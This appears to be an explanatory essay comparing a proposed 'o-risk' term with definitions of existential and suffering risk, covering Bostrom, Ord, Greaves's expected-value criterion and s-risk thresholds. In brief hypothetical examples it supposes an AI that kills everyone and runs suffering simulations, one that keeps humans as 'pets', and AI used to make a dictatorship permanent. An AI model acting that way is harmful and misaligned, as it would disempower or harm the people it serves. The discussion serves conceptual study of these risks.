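# Existential risk, suffering risk and merely suboptimal futures: is another term needed?

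## What is the proposal for "o-risk", and what does it start from?

O-risk is a proposed term for the risk that humanity's long-term future will be acceptable but much worse than it could have been. Liam Robins suggested it on 4 February 2026 in *Liam Robins's Quick takes* (2026), his page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. People there already use two terms for ways the future could go badly. An existential risk, or x-risk, threatens to destroy most of what the future could have been worth, through human extinction or otherwise. A suffering risk, or s-risk, threatens suffering on an astronomical scale. Robins thought there was no term for a future that is merely fine.

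Most people who use these terms are longtermists. They believe that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, as the philosopher William MacAskill explained in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger view, that the effects of today's most important decisions on the far future matter more than anything else about those decisions.

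### The post and the reply

Robins started from MacAskill's argument that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a decent future may still fall far short of the best one we could achieve. Robins named no particular essay, but the most likely source is *Better Futures*, a series that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. Its opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), distinguishes "surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or humanity's permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", which means making the future better if we do avoid them. MacAskill argued that flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as surviving. Forethought's page on MacAskill also lists several essays from January 2026, including MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which appeared two weeks before Robins's post and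 argued that people who care about the far future should not aim only at reducing existential risk.

In his post, Robins described x-risks as things that could cause human extinction, and s-risks as things that could cause widespread future suffering among conscious beings. An o-risk would leave the long-term future "okay, but much worse than it would optimally be". His definition of x-risk is narrower than the published ones. MacAskill and Assadi hold that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, and they count a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as one. If x-risk means only extinction, neither x-risk nor s-risk clearly covers such a regime unless it also causes vast suffering. Some of the gap Robins saw therefore comes from his narrow definition of x-risk.

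Robins defines o-risk in terms of a future that is good enough to count as okay but much worse than the best one available. He put no number on either threshold and did not say whether the "o" stands for "okay" or "optimal". O-risk is narrower than a failure of what MacAskill calls Flourishing. MacAskill includes s-risks under Flourishing because they concern how the future goes given survival, so a failure to flourish can mean anything from a future worse than extinction to one that falls a little short of ideal, while o-risk covers only disappointing futures that are still worth having.

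The one reply came about thirteen hours later from a forum user named Charlie_Guthmann, who didn't mind the word and thought it had some use. But Guthmann suggested that "s-risk" more or less works here already, since an o-risk would be an s-risk on a smaller scale. This isn't obvious, because an acceptable future need not contain much suffering. Guthmann also linked to an older post that arranges longtermist concepts in a hierarchy, and described it as only indirectly related.

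Robins's thread had gained no further replies by October 2026. Web searches that month found no other use of "o-risk", though they did not cover academic preprints or news archives. The forum discussed the subject again in April 2026, when it devoted a week to *Better Futures*. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, described the choice as one between avoiding near-term catastrophes and improving the futures in which we survive. Another post on the forum, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, used MacAskill's terms, survival and flourishing.

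A post and one reply are too little to count as a debate. But they raise the larger question of whether the established categories leave out a kind of loss that matters, and whether naming that loss would help people think about it or just add jargon.

### Risk, event and outcome

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives several technical senses. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, such as lung cancer in smokers, or the cause of such an event, such as smoking. It can also be the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by some measure of severity. The last of these is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Robins's "things which could cause" extinction are risks in the second sense.

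In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is a type of possible event, from an existential risk, which is the risk of such an event. Aird (2020) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and remarks that it is arguably obvious but that people often overlook it.

The outcome is different from both the risk and the event. Suppose the world's governments might one day set up a single permanent authority. The risk is the chance that they do it, the event is the founding of the authority, and the outcome is all the history that follows, which could be tyrannical, dull or splendid depending on who runs the authority and what they value. MacAskill and Assadi list the creation of a permanent world government among possible moments of lock-in, their term for events after which values, institutions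 or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Two people could agree on the probability of such an event and still disagree about whether to fear it, because they expect different outcomes.

Extinction is an event that largely settles how humanity's future went, but a merely acceptable future need not begin with any identifiable event. MacAskill thinks that a flourishing future is a narrow target and that future people are unlikely to home in on it. If he is right, civilisation could settle into a mediocre course without anything going wrong at a particular moment. In ordinary speech, "risk" also suggests a mishap that will probably not happen, whereas MacAskill's estimates imply that we should expect a future far below the best if we survive. Robins's definition describes only how the future turns out, so it does not specify what event, if any, an o-risk is a risk of.

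### Expected value

Comparing these risks requires a way to value each outcome. One scale puts immediate, painless extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 100. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

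The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. MacAskill illustrates his case with figures that he describes as close to his own views. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, its future is worth 10. If failure to survive is worth 0, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Removing every threat to survival would raise the expected value from 8 to 10, a gain of 2. If the threats remained but the surviving future became as good as it feasibly could be, the expected value would be 0.8 × 100 = 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as large. Even a modest improvement in the surviving future, from 10 to 12.5, would do as much good as making survival certain, because 0.8 × 12.5 is also 10.

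This result depends heavily on the figure of 10. If surviving futures were worth 90 by default, the starting value would be 72. Making survival certain would then add 18, while making surviving futures perfect would add only 8. So anyone who expects a surviving civilisation to do nearly as well as it could has little reason to worry about the loss that concerns MacAskill and Robins.

The 10 is also an average over many possible futures. Almost every surviving civilisation might end up at around 10, or one in ten might reach 100 while the rest achieve next to nothing. Because "o-risk" refers to particular futures rather than an average, it would describe very different futures in these two cases.

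### Placing futures on the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill define how good a future is through choices between gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as a lesser future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. The same method can score any future, including one worse than extinction. A future scores 10 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A future scores −100 if a coin toss between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, because the good and bad halves cancel out.

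Uncomfortably, the method implies that if a wonderful future scores only 50, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to having that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many wonderful futures do fall this far short, but acknowledge that this does not seem intuitively obvious. Someone who recoils from the gamble is in effect giving the wonderful future a higher score. They also note that not every reasonable moral view allows futures to be scored this way, although a wide variety do, including views that judge actions by more than their consequences.

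Four futures show how the scale works:

- **Extinction** scores 0 by stipulation. The word "painless" keeps the suffering of the dying out of the zero point.
- **A future of mass misery**, with vast numbers of beings whose lives are worse than no life at all, scores below 0.
- **An acceptable future** scores above 0 and well short of 90, and people disagree sharply about where in that range it belongs.
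- **A near-best future** scores 90 or more.

MacAskill's diagram starts at zero, which makes the negative part of the scale easy to overlook. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to make a more focused argument, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or worth ignoring. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) includes them, plotting the value of the future on an axis that extends in both directions from zero.

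How a future scores depends on one's ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose would score this world at 50 or higher. Someone who judges a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing might put it barely above 0, because a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to one solar system. MacAskill's diagram also places common-sense utopia near the bottom, not far above a continuation of the present day.

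What belongs at the top of the scale also depends on moral views. On certain environmentalist or suffering-focused views, widespread settlement of other star systems could itself be a moral catastrophe, so one person may put a galactic civilisation near 100 while another hopes it never exists. A mixed future can fall above or below zero depending on how much happiness someone thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. People who agree on every fact about life in common-sense utopia may therefore still disagree about whether a civilisation that stopped there had suffered the loss that Robins wanted to name.

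## What counts as an existential risk?

Robins used "x-risk" for things that could cause human extinction, but the term had a broader meaning from the start. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* credits this paper with introducing the term. On Bostrom's definition, humanity could survive for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if something had drastically and permanently reduced its potential. Later definitions also cover more than extinction. It is hard to say exactly what humanity loses in the cases where it survives, and how to measure the loss.

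### Bostrom's first definition

Bostrom arrived at his definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

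"Terminal" outcomes include some that people survive. Bostrom's examples for a single person include permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. Someone who suffers either stays alive but loses most of their chance to live the sort of life they hoped for, and a disaster could do the same to humanity as a whole.

Neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be an existential catastrophe in this sense, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and demoting historical violence on a planetary scale. Bostrom had said that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or unserious. The chapter also describes endurable risks as those that stop short of extinction, which isn't quite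 right, because a disaster that humanity survives but never recovers from is terminal in Bostrom's sense. Still, the criticism identifies a real feature of the definition, which is that an event counts as existential only if it permanently damages humanity's prospects, however much suffering it causes.

Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as the release of an engineered virus. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. For example, civilisation might collapse and fail to recover because earlier generations had used up the most easily extracted coal and oil. Or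 a world government might permanently halt technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined a stable, intolerant world government, based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree. This could happen if beings who spend everything on expansion outcompete those who spend something on play and other unproductive "hobbies". The hobbyists might eventually vanish, and the most successful ways of life might not even involve consciousness. Nobody would have to cause a disaster, but Bostrom thought that near-term choices could determine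 whether we end up on such a path.

Bostrom took these survivable outcomes seriously. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability and thought evolutionary whimpers should weigh heavily in long-term strategy.

Under Bostrom's definition, failing to develop advanced technology is itself an existential disaster, so a peaceful civilisation that stayed at our present level forever would have suffered one. We also can't identify shrieks without deciding what is desirable. Bostrom pointed out that if a desirable future must include as many people alive today as possible, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would have died by then. He left open whether "desirable" should be defined that way.

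### The later definitions

Bostrom published a revised definition in 2013, which Greaves thinks is probably the most cited. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" makes explicit a point Bostrom had already accepted in 2002. Nothing can live forever in a universe that is running out of usable energy, so dying out after a very long history in which humanity had realised a good part of its potential would not be an existential catastrophe. The word "desirable" makes clear that only worthwhile possibilities matter. For example, if humanity permanently lost the ability to wage interstellar war, it would have fewer options but might be no worse off.

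Bostrom also replaced his four kinds of existential risk. The new classes depend on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive capacity and control over nature as it could feasibly get. Human extinction has its own class, which covers humanity dying out before maturity, for instance in a pandemic. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom's 2002 scenario of hostile aliens conquering an advanced civilisation would fit here.

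The remaining class, flawed realisation, is the most relevant to a disappointing future. In this class, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. The flaw is dismal if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could have realised, and irremediable if no one can feasibly correct it later. One example is a civilisation of highly capable machines that have replaced us but are not conscious. It might be very rich and productive, but arguably no one would exist to enjoy it. A future can be a flawed realisation without poverty, misery or even tyranny, provided that most of the achievable value is lost. A future that realised, say, two thirds of that value would therefore not seem to qualify.

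In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined existential risk more briefly, as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He didn't mention extinction separately because it is one way of destroying that potential. For Ord, losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse of civilisation must be global to qualify, so the fall of a single society, however advanced, is not enough.

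The three classifications overlap a good deal, but their boundaries differ. The table applies each to the same five futures.

| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone this century | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A world government halts technological progress for good, but people live comfortably | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia, if it has "little or no value" |
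| An advanced but repressive regime permanently allows only a tiny part of the good it could achieve | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Hostile aliens destroy a flourishing advanced civilisation | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

How to classify the comfortable world in the third row depends heavily on wording. It clearly belongs under permanent stagnation, but it is a dystopia in Ord's sense only if "little value" means little compared with what humanity could have achieved. Most people would probably not call it "terrible".

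Ord and Bostrom also use "humanity" broadly. Ord includes any new moral agents we give rise to, and Bostrom includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Neither thinks it would necessarily be a catastrophe if our descendants stopped being *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post about these definitions, adds that Ord cares about more than what happens to humans. His definition focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, but the value of what they do also depends on how it affects animals and others. The post therefore takes "potential" to mean the potential of humanity or its descendants to cause morally valuable outcomes. It rejects a broader definition based on the potential for value in the universe as a whole, because alien civilisations might create value whatever happens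 to us, and human extinction might then not be an existential catastrophe.

People have also objected to the requirement of permanence. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that a disaster could cripple civilisation for billions of years without counting as existential, as long as civilisation eventually recovered. That seems strange, because such a long delay could remove nearly as much value as a permanent loss. This suggests that we should care about how much value a disaster removes, and about permanence mainly because permanent losses tend to be large.

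### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* describes a later version of Bostrom's grid, drawn up with Milan Ćirković. Global catastrophic risks take up four of its boxes, and existential risks take up only the most extreme one, for harms that are terminal and affect all later generations. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would therefore be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Existential risk is usually treated as a special case of global catastrophic risk, but Bostrom's whimpers do not fit this classification well, because a civilisation could lose what made it valuable so slowly that no generation saw anything it would call a catastrophe.

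### Greaves on extinction and lost value

None of these definitions specifies exactly how to measure lost potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* tries to do this by proposing a definition, finding cases it gets wrong, and revising it.

Greaves begins with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. She refines it for reasons that Bostrom and Ord had already recognised. The extinction has to be premature, and it would not count if successors with our intelligence and capacity for experience survived. The revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

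Greaves finds even this version too narrow. A nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever re-emerging. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening human extinction. People who study existential risk worry about these outcomes for much the same reasons that they worry about extinction, so she wants a concept that covers them all.

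People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. On some moral views, the happiness of people who would otherwise never have existed matters little. On others, preventing suffering matters so much that a future with no one in it might be no loss. Some people think humans do so much harm to other species that our early extinction would be good. But Greaves thinks even they would have a use for a concept that covers a permanent dictatorship. For simplicity, she assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, and she calls any event that is about as bad, or worse, an existential catastrophe.

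One way to make this precise is to judge events by how history actually turns out. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes this value to be whatever we would lose if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. On the scale from the previous section, where extinction is 0, this value is the future's score.

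On this definition, people living through an existential catastrophe could never be sure that it was one. If a dictatorship seized the world tomorrow and looked certain to last, it might still fall within a decade, and then its rise would not have been an existential catastrophe. We could still try to prevent such a takeover, because the *risk* of a catastrophe depends on what is likely, not on what eventually happens.

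A stranger problem comes from how unpredictable history is. Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay affects when other people meet and have children, and a century later someone who would otherwise not have been born founds a permanent world dictatorship. Your help brought about the loss of most of humanity's future, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little odd but not necessarily wrong. Calling it one would give us no reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing is just as likely to lead to disaster.

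Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would avoid this result, but it would also exclude the cases the concept is meant to cover, because most of the loss in an existential catastrophe comes afterwards, across the whole of the future. The rule works fairly well for ordinary disasters. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, whereas the dictatorship is not part of crossing the road. We could instead count only losses that an event brings about in a reasonably predictable way, but Greaves thinks that anyone who goes that far might as well define the concept in terms of expected value.

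### The inequality

On this approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. In slightly simplified notation, C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X)).

The left-hand side is the drop in expected value that C would cause, and the bracket on the right is the drop that immediate extinction would cause. C counts if the first drop is more than α times the second, where the loss threshold α is some large fraction below 1. Greaves thinks any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary and mentions both 90% and 50% as reasonable.

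On MacAskill's illustrative figures from the previous section, the future has an expected value of 8, which extinction would reduce to 0. With a threshold of 90%, C has to remove more than 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so it counts only if it leaves an expected value below 0.8. With a threshold of 50%, C counts if it leaves less than 4. A future of mass misery worth −100 would qualify on either threshold, because the loss would be 108, compared with 8 for extinction. These losses are measured from the expected value of 8, not from the 100 that the best feasible future is worth.

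The inequality also shows why Greaves needs to assume that extinction would be bad. If someone thinks the future is worth −8 on average, extinction would be an improvement, so the right-hand side would be negative and even an event that changes nothing would satisfy the inequality. Greaves accepts that people with this kind of view would need a different benchmark.

She also has to say whose probabilities to use. She prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely things are given the evidence someone has, whether or not that person has worked this out correctly. Bostrom had taken a similar view of risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because the people who carried it out could not rule out disaster given what they knew.

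### Causing a catastrophe and learning of one

Expected value changes when people get new information, which creates a problem that Greaves illustrates with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have AI technology that makes their rule permanent, and only the inner core of the regime knows this. Then everyone else finds out. The discovery is terrible news, but intuitively the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictatorship took over.

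Whether the inequality gives this answer depends on how we calculate "E(V if C)". The usual method is conditioning, in which we treat C as news and update everything that it is evidence for. Suppose, for illustration, that people's evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, that a permanent regime makes the future worth 0, and that overthrowing it would make the future worth 8. The expected value before the discovery is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If strong evidence of permanence then raises the probability to 99%, the expected value falls to 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. Almost all of the expected value is lost, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

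Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what would happen if C occurred, holding fixed everything that C doesn't cause, rather than what we would learn from C. Finding evidence that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 7.2, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. It sounds peculiar to treat permanence as unlikely while imagining that people have found strong evidence for it, but in most of the possibilities we are now considering, that evidence is misleading.

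The method comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it to separate what an action causes from what it is merely evidence for. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which choosing one option is evidence that you will get a large prize but does not cause you to get it.

The takeover counts as the catastrophe only if we describe it as the start of a *permanent* dictatorship. If we describe it simply as a dictatorship taking over, and the evidence suggests that such regimes usually fall, the expected loss might be too small to count. So even Greaves's preferred method depends on how we describe the event.

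It also has trouble with disasters that everyone already knows about. Suppose a dictatorship permanently took control in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. By 2023 our evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened no longer lowers the expected value of the future. The takeover therefore seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence available before it happened, which would make it count.

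Objective probabilities would avoid both problems. The objective chance that people would overthrow the secret dictatorship was tiny from the beginning, so it could hardly fall further when they learned the truth. But we would have to specify which chances we mean. At the level of fundamental physics, the future might already be determined. Greaves considers using the chances in our ordinary, large-scale theories, which let us say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads whatever the physics of each toss. But psychology, biology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which should supply the chances. She leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but allows that others might reasonably choose differently.

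### What is "potential"?

Greaves then returns to the idea of lost potential, which Bostrom and Ord both use. On the most literal interpretation, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, so an existential catastrophe would be an event that rules out all the best futures.

One objection to the literal interpretation is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there is a minuscule chance that a random quantum fluctuation would reassemble humanity. Greaves makes a more practical objection with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but a revolt has about a 1% chance of succeeding. The best future is still possible, so on the literal interpretation humanity has lost none of its potential. Yet it would be very odd to deny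 that an existential catastrophe had occurred just because of that 1% chance.

Expected value handles the case easily. If the dictatorship's future is worth 0 and a successful revolt would restore our earlier prospects, worth 8, the takeover reduces expected value from 8 to 0.08. That 99% loss exceeds both thresholds Greaves mentions. If the revolt succeeds, she would say that an existential catastrophe happened and that extraordinary luck later reversed it.

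We might instead define humanity's potential as how well things would go, on average, if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. Ord discusses this interpretation, which has some appeal because we often say that people have potential they will probably waste. Greaves rejects it because many of the scenarios that worry people are bad precisely because we don't expect humanity to act well in them. A dictatorship, for example, looks less dangerous if we assume that everyone will do the best thing available.

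She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to speak of expected value directly. On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes a permanent loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. She includes "permanent" to rule out an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, before everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but people who study existential risk are concerned with losses that continue through the rest of history. The word makes the concept narrower and more informative, though omitting it would make the concept simpler and avoid IEET's objection about disasters that last for billions of years.

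Greaves holds these conclusions tentatively. She says she has no conclusive argument for equating potential with expected value or for using imaging, and she thinks a definition based on how history actually turns out is a reasonable alternative. She mainly wants people to make clear which definition they are using. The choice matters for civilisations that keep their options open but never make good use of them. Such a civilisation has lost no potential if potential means the best future still possible, but it may have lost a great deal if potential means expected value, depending on how likely it was to do better in the first place.

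## What counts as an s-risk, and is an o-risk a smaller one?

An existential catastrophe can be any great loss of value, but an s-risk concerns only suffering, and most definitions leave out how much happiness comes with it. Guthmann called an o-risk a smaller s-risk. So whether he was right depends on how much suffering an s-risk requires, and on whether a future can be badly disappointing without containing much suffering.

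### How much suffering?

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They built on Bostrom's grid of risks, whose 2013 version had a column for "hellish" harms, worse than terminal ones, but gave no concrete examples. Sotala and Gloor argue that some risks do belong in that column. People commonly believe in fates worse than death, and in one survey they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be such fates. The patients were mostly guessing about conditions they had not lived through, but some people who do live with such conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor reason that if a person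 can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation can suffer one worse than extinction.

A future can be an s-risk even if most of its population isn't suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in hellish conditions, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Sotala and Gloor call this an *astronomical suffering outcome*, in which the sufferers are a small part of the population but their suffering still exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber them among everyone who will ever live. A future can fit more than one of these descriptions.

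In the conference talk *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) used a story from the television series *Black Mirror* to distinguish the severity of suffering from its scale. In the story, an uploaded human mind refuses to work as a man's virtual butler, so he speeds up her time and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said that this was not an s-risk because it happens to one person, but it would be one if it happened to a vast population of uploaded minds.

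Nobody in the story wants suffering for its own sake, and the same could be true of an s-risk. Baumann (2017) gives the example of factory farming, which exists because it is profitable and technically feasible, not because people want animals to suffer. Baumann calls such risks incidental. A future economy might, for example, run enormous numbers of "suffering subroutines", useful software that happens to work like the parts of our brains that produce pain. Other s-risks are agential: someone causes the suffering on purpose, out of sadism or as a weapon in a conflict. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, can occur without anyone causing them.

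The definition has changed since 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the main research group in this area and Daniel's former employer, now defines s-risks as risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* credits the wording to an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Gloor explained the change in a 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under the older definition, a galaxy-wide utopia where people still had occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, and readers took this to mean that someone wanted to prevent the utopia. The older definition also made s-risks look unimportant, because it covered outcomes that even people strongly focused on suffering would not prioritize.

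Here is how the newer threshold works. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the future will contain 10 units of suffering and a 1% chance that it will contain 100,000. The expected amount is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 1,010.

The unlikely disaster accounts for nearly all of the expected suffering. A future with 10 units has only about 1% of the expected amount, so it probably isn't significant in the required sense, even if each unit is larger than all the suffering in history. This fits the *Beginner's guide*, which recommends focusing on preventing the worst futures rather than moving typical ones towards no suffering, because some futures could be far worse than typical. But the threshold then depends on our forecasts. If we learned that the 1% disaster was impossible, the expected amount would fall to 10, and an event that added 5 units would look significant even though the event itself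 hadn't changed.

Some people still use the older threshold. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives the relative definition first and then the older one when comparing s-risks with existential risks. Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* refers to astronomical amounts of *total* suffering on an unprecedented scale. Rozas (2023), reviewing the book, objected that this is both too restrictive and too permissive. It is too restrictive because industrial animal farming, despite its horrors, would not count as a realized s-risk, whereas Rozas would include any scenario with "substantial amounts of suffering". It is too permissive because it could include a universe full of people whose lives are amazing except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort, a case much like Gloor's headaches. With enough people, those minutes add up to an astronomical total.

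Rozas considers counting average wellbeing instead, or only lives that contain more bad than good, and admits that these measures have unpalatable implications too. Rozas's preferred wording doesn't obviously help, since the discomfort also adds up to a substantial amount. Sotala and Gloor avoid the problem by including the word "severe", which Baumann's definitions leave out.

One researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum uses "s-risk" much more strictly, only for cases with enough suffering to make the total value of the future negative. Such a future scores below 0 on the scale used here, and painless extinction would be preferable to it.

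The table applies the four thresholds to three imaginary galaxies.

| An s-risk requires | Happy galaxy with mild headaches | Galaxy one quarter miserable, three quarters happy | Galaxy mostly miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe suffering far beyond all of Earth's history (Sotala and Gloor) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total suffering on an unprecedented, astronomical scale (Baumann's book) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
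| Suffering that is significant relative to what we expect (Althaus and Gloor) | Very probably not | Probably, unless we expect far worse | Yes, unless we expect far worse |
| Enough suffering to make the future's total value negative | No | Not if happiness and suffering weigh equally | Yes |

### Where s-risks and existential risks overlap

Daniel originally presented s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risk. LessWrong's topic page, *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, likewise treats them as an example of existential risk under Bostrom's definition. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), Aird considers it equally mistaken to treat s-risks as a subclass of existential risk and to treat the two as entirely separate. Aird draws them as overlapping circles and uses "suffering catastrophe" for the event, reserving "s-risk" for the chance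 of it.

A stable worldwide totalitarian regime that kept billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations would belong in both the existential and the suffering catastrophe circles. So might a future that its inhabitants like, if they spread wild animals to other planets or created huge numbers of digital minds without realising that those beings suffer. Such a future would involve no sudden wave of deaths or economic damage, which is why some suffering catastrophes fall outside Aird's third circle, for global catastrophes. Extinction could also belong in both circles if an AI killed everyone and then ran vast numbers of simulations containing sentient beings.

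An empty universe is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe without mass suffering, but another case is more useful for the question about o-risks. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* sorts outcomes by whether humanity dies out and whether there is immense suffering. Its example of an outcome with neither is an AI that keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without making them miserable. Humanity survives in some comfort but loses most of what it might have become.

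The remaining region, for suffering catastrophes that are not existential, is the most contested. In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk added a qualification to Daniel's talk, asking readers to imagine a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters filled with happiness. If the happiness outweighs the suffering, humanity might reach its full potential in such a universe, and there would be an s-risk without an existential risk. The value of that universe depends on how heavily suffering is weighted against happiness. Let an entirely happy universe be worth 100. If a unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 25 = 50. If suffering weighs three times as much, it is worth 75 − 75 = 0, the same as extinction. At any higher weight it is worse than extinction, and so is an existential catastrophe as well as a suffering catastrophe.

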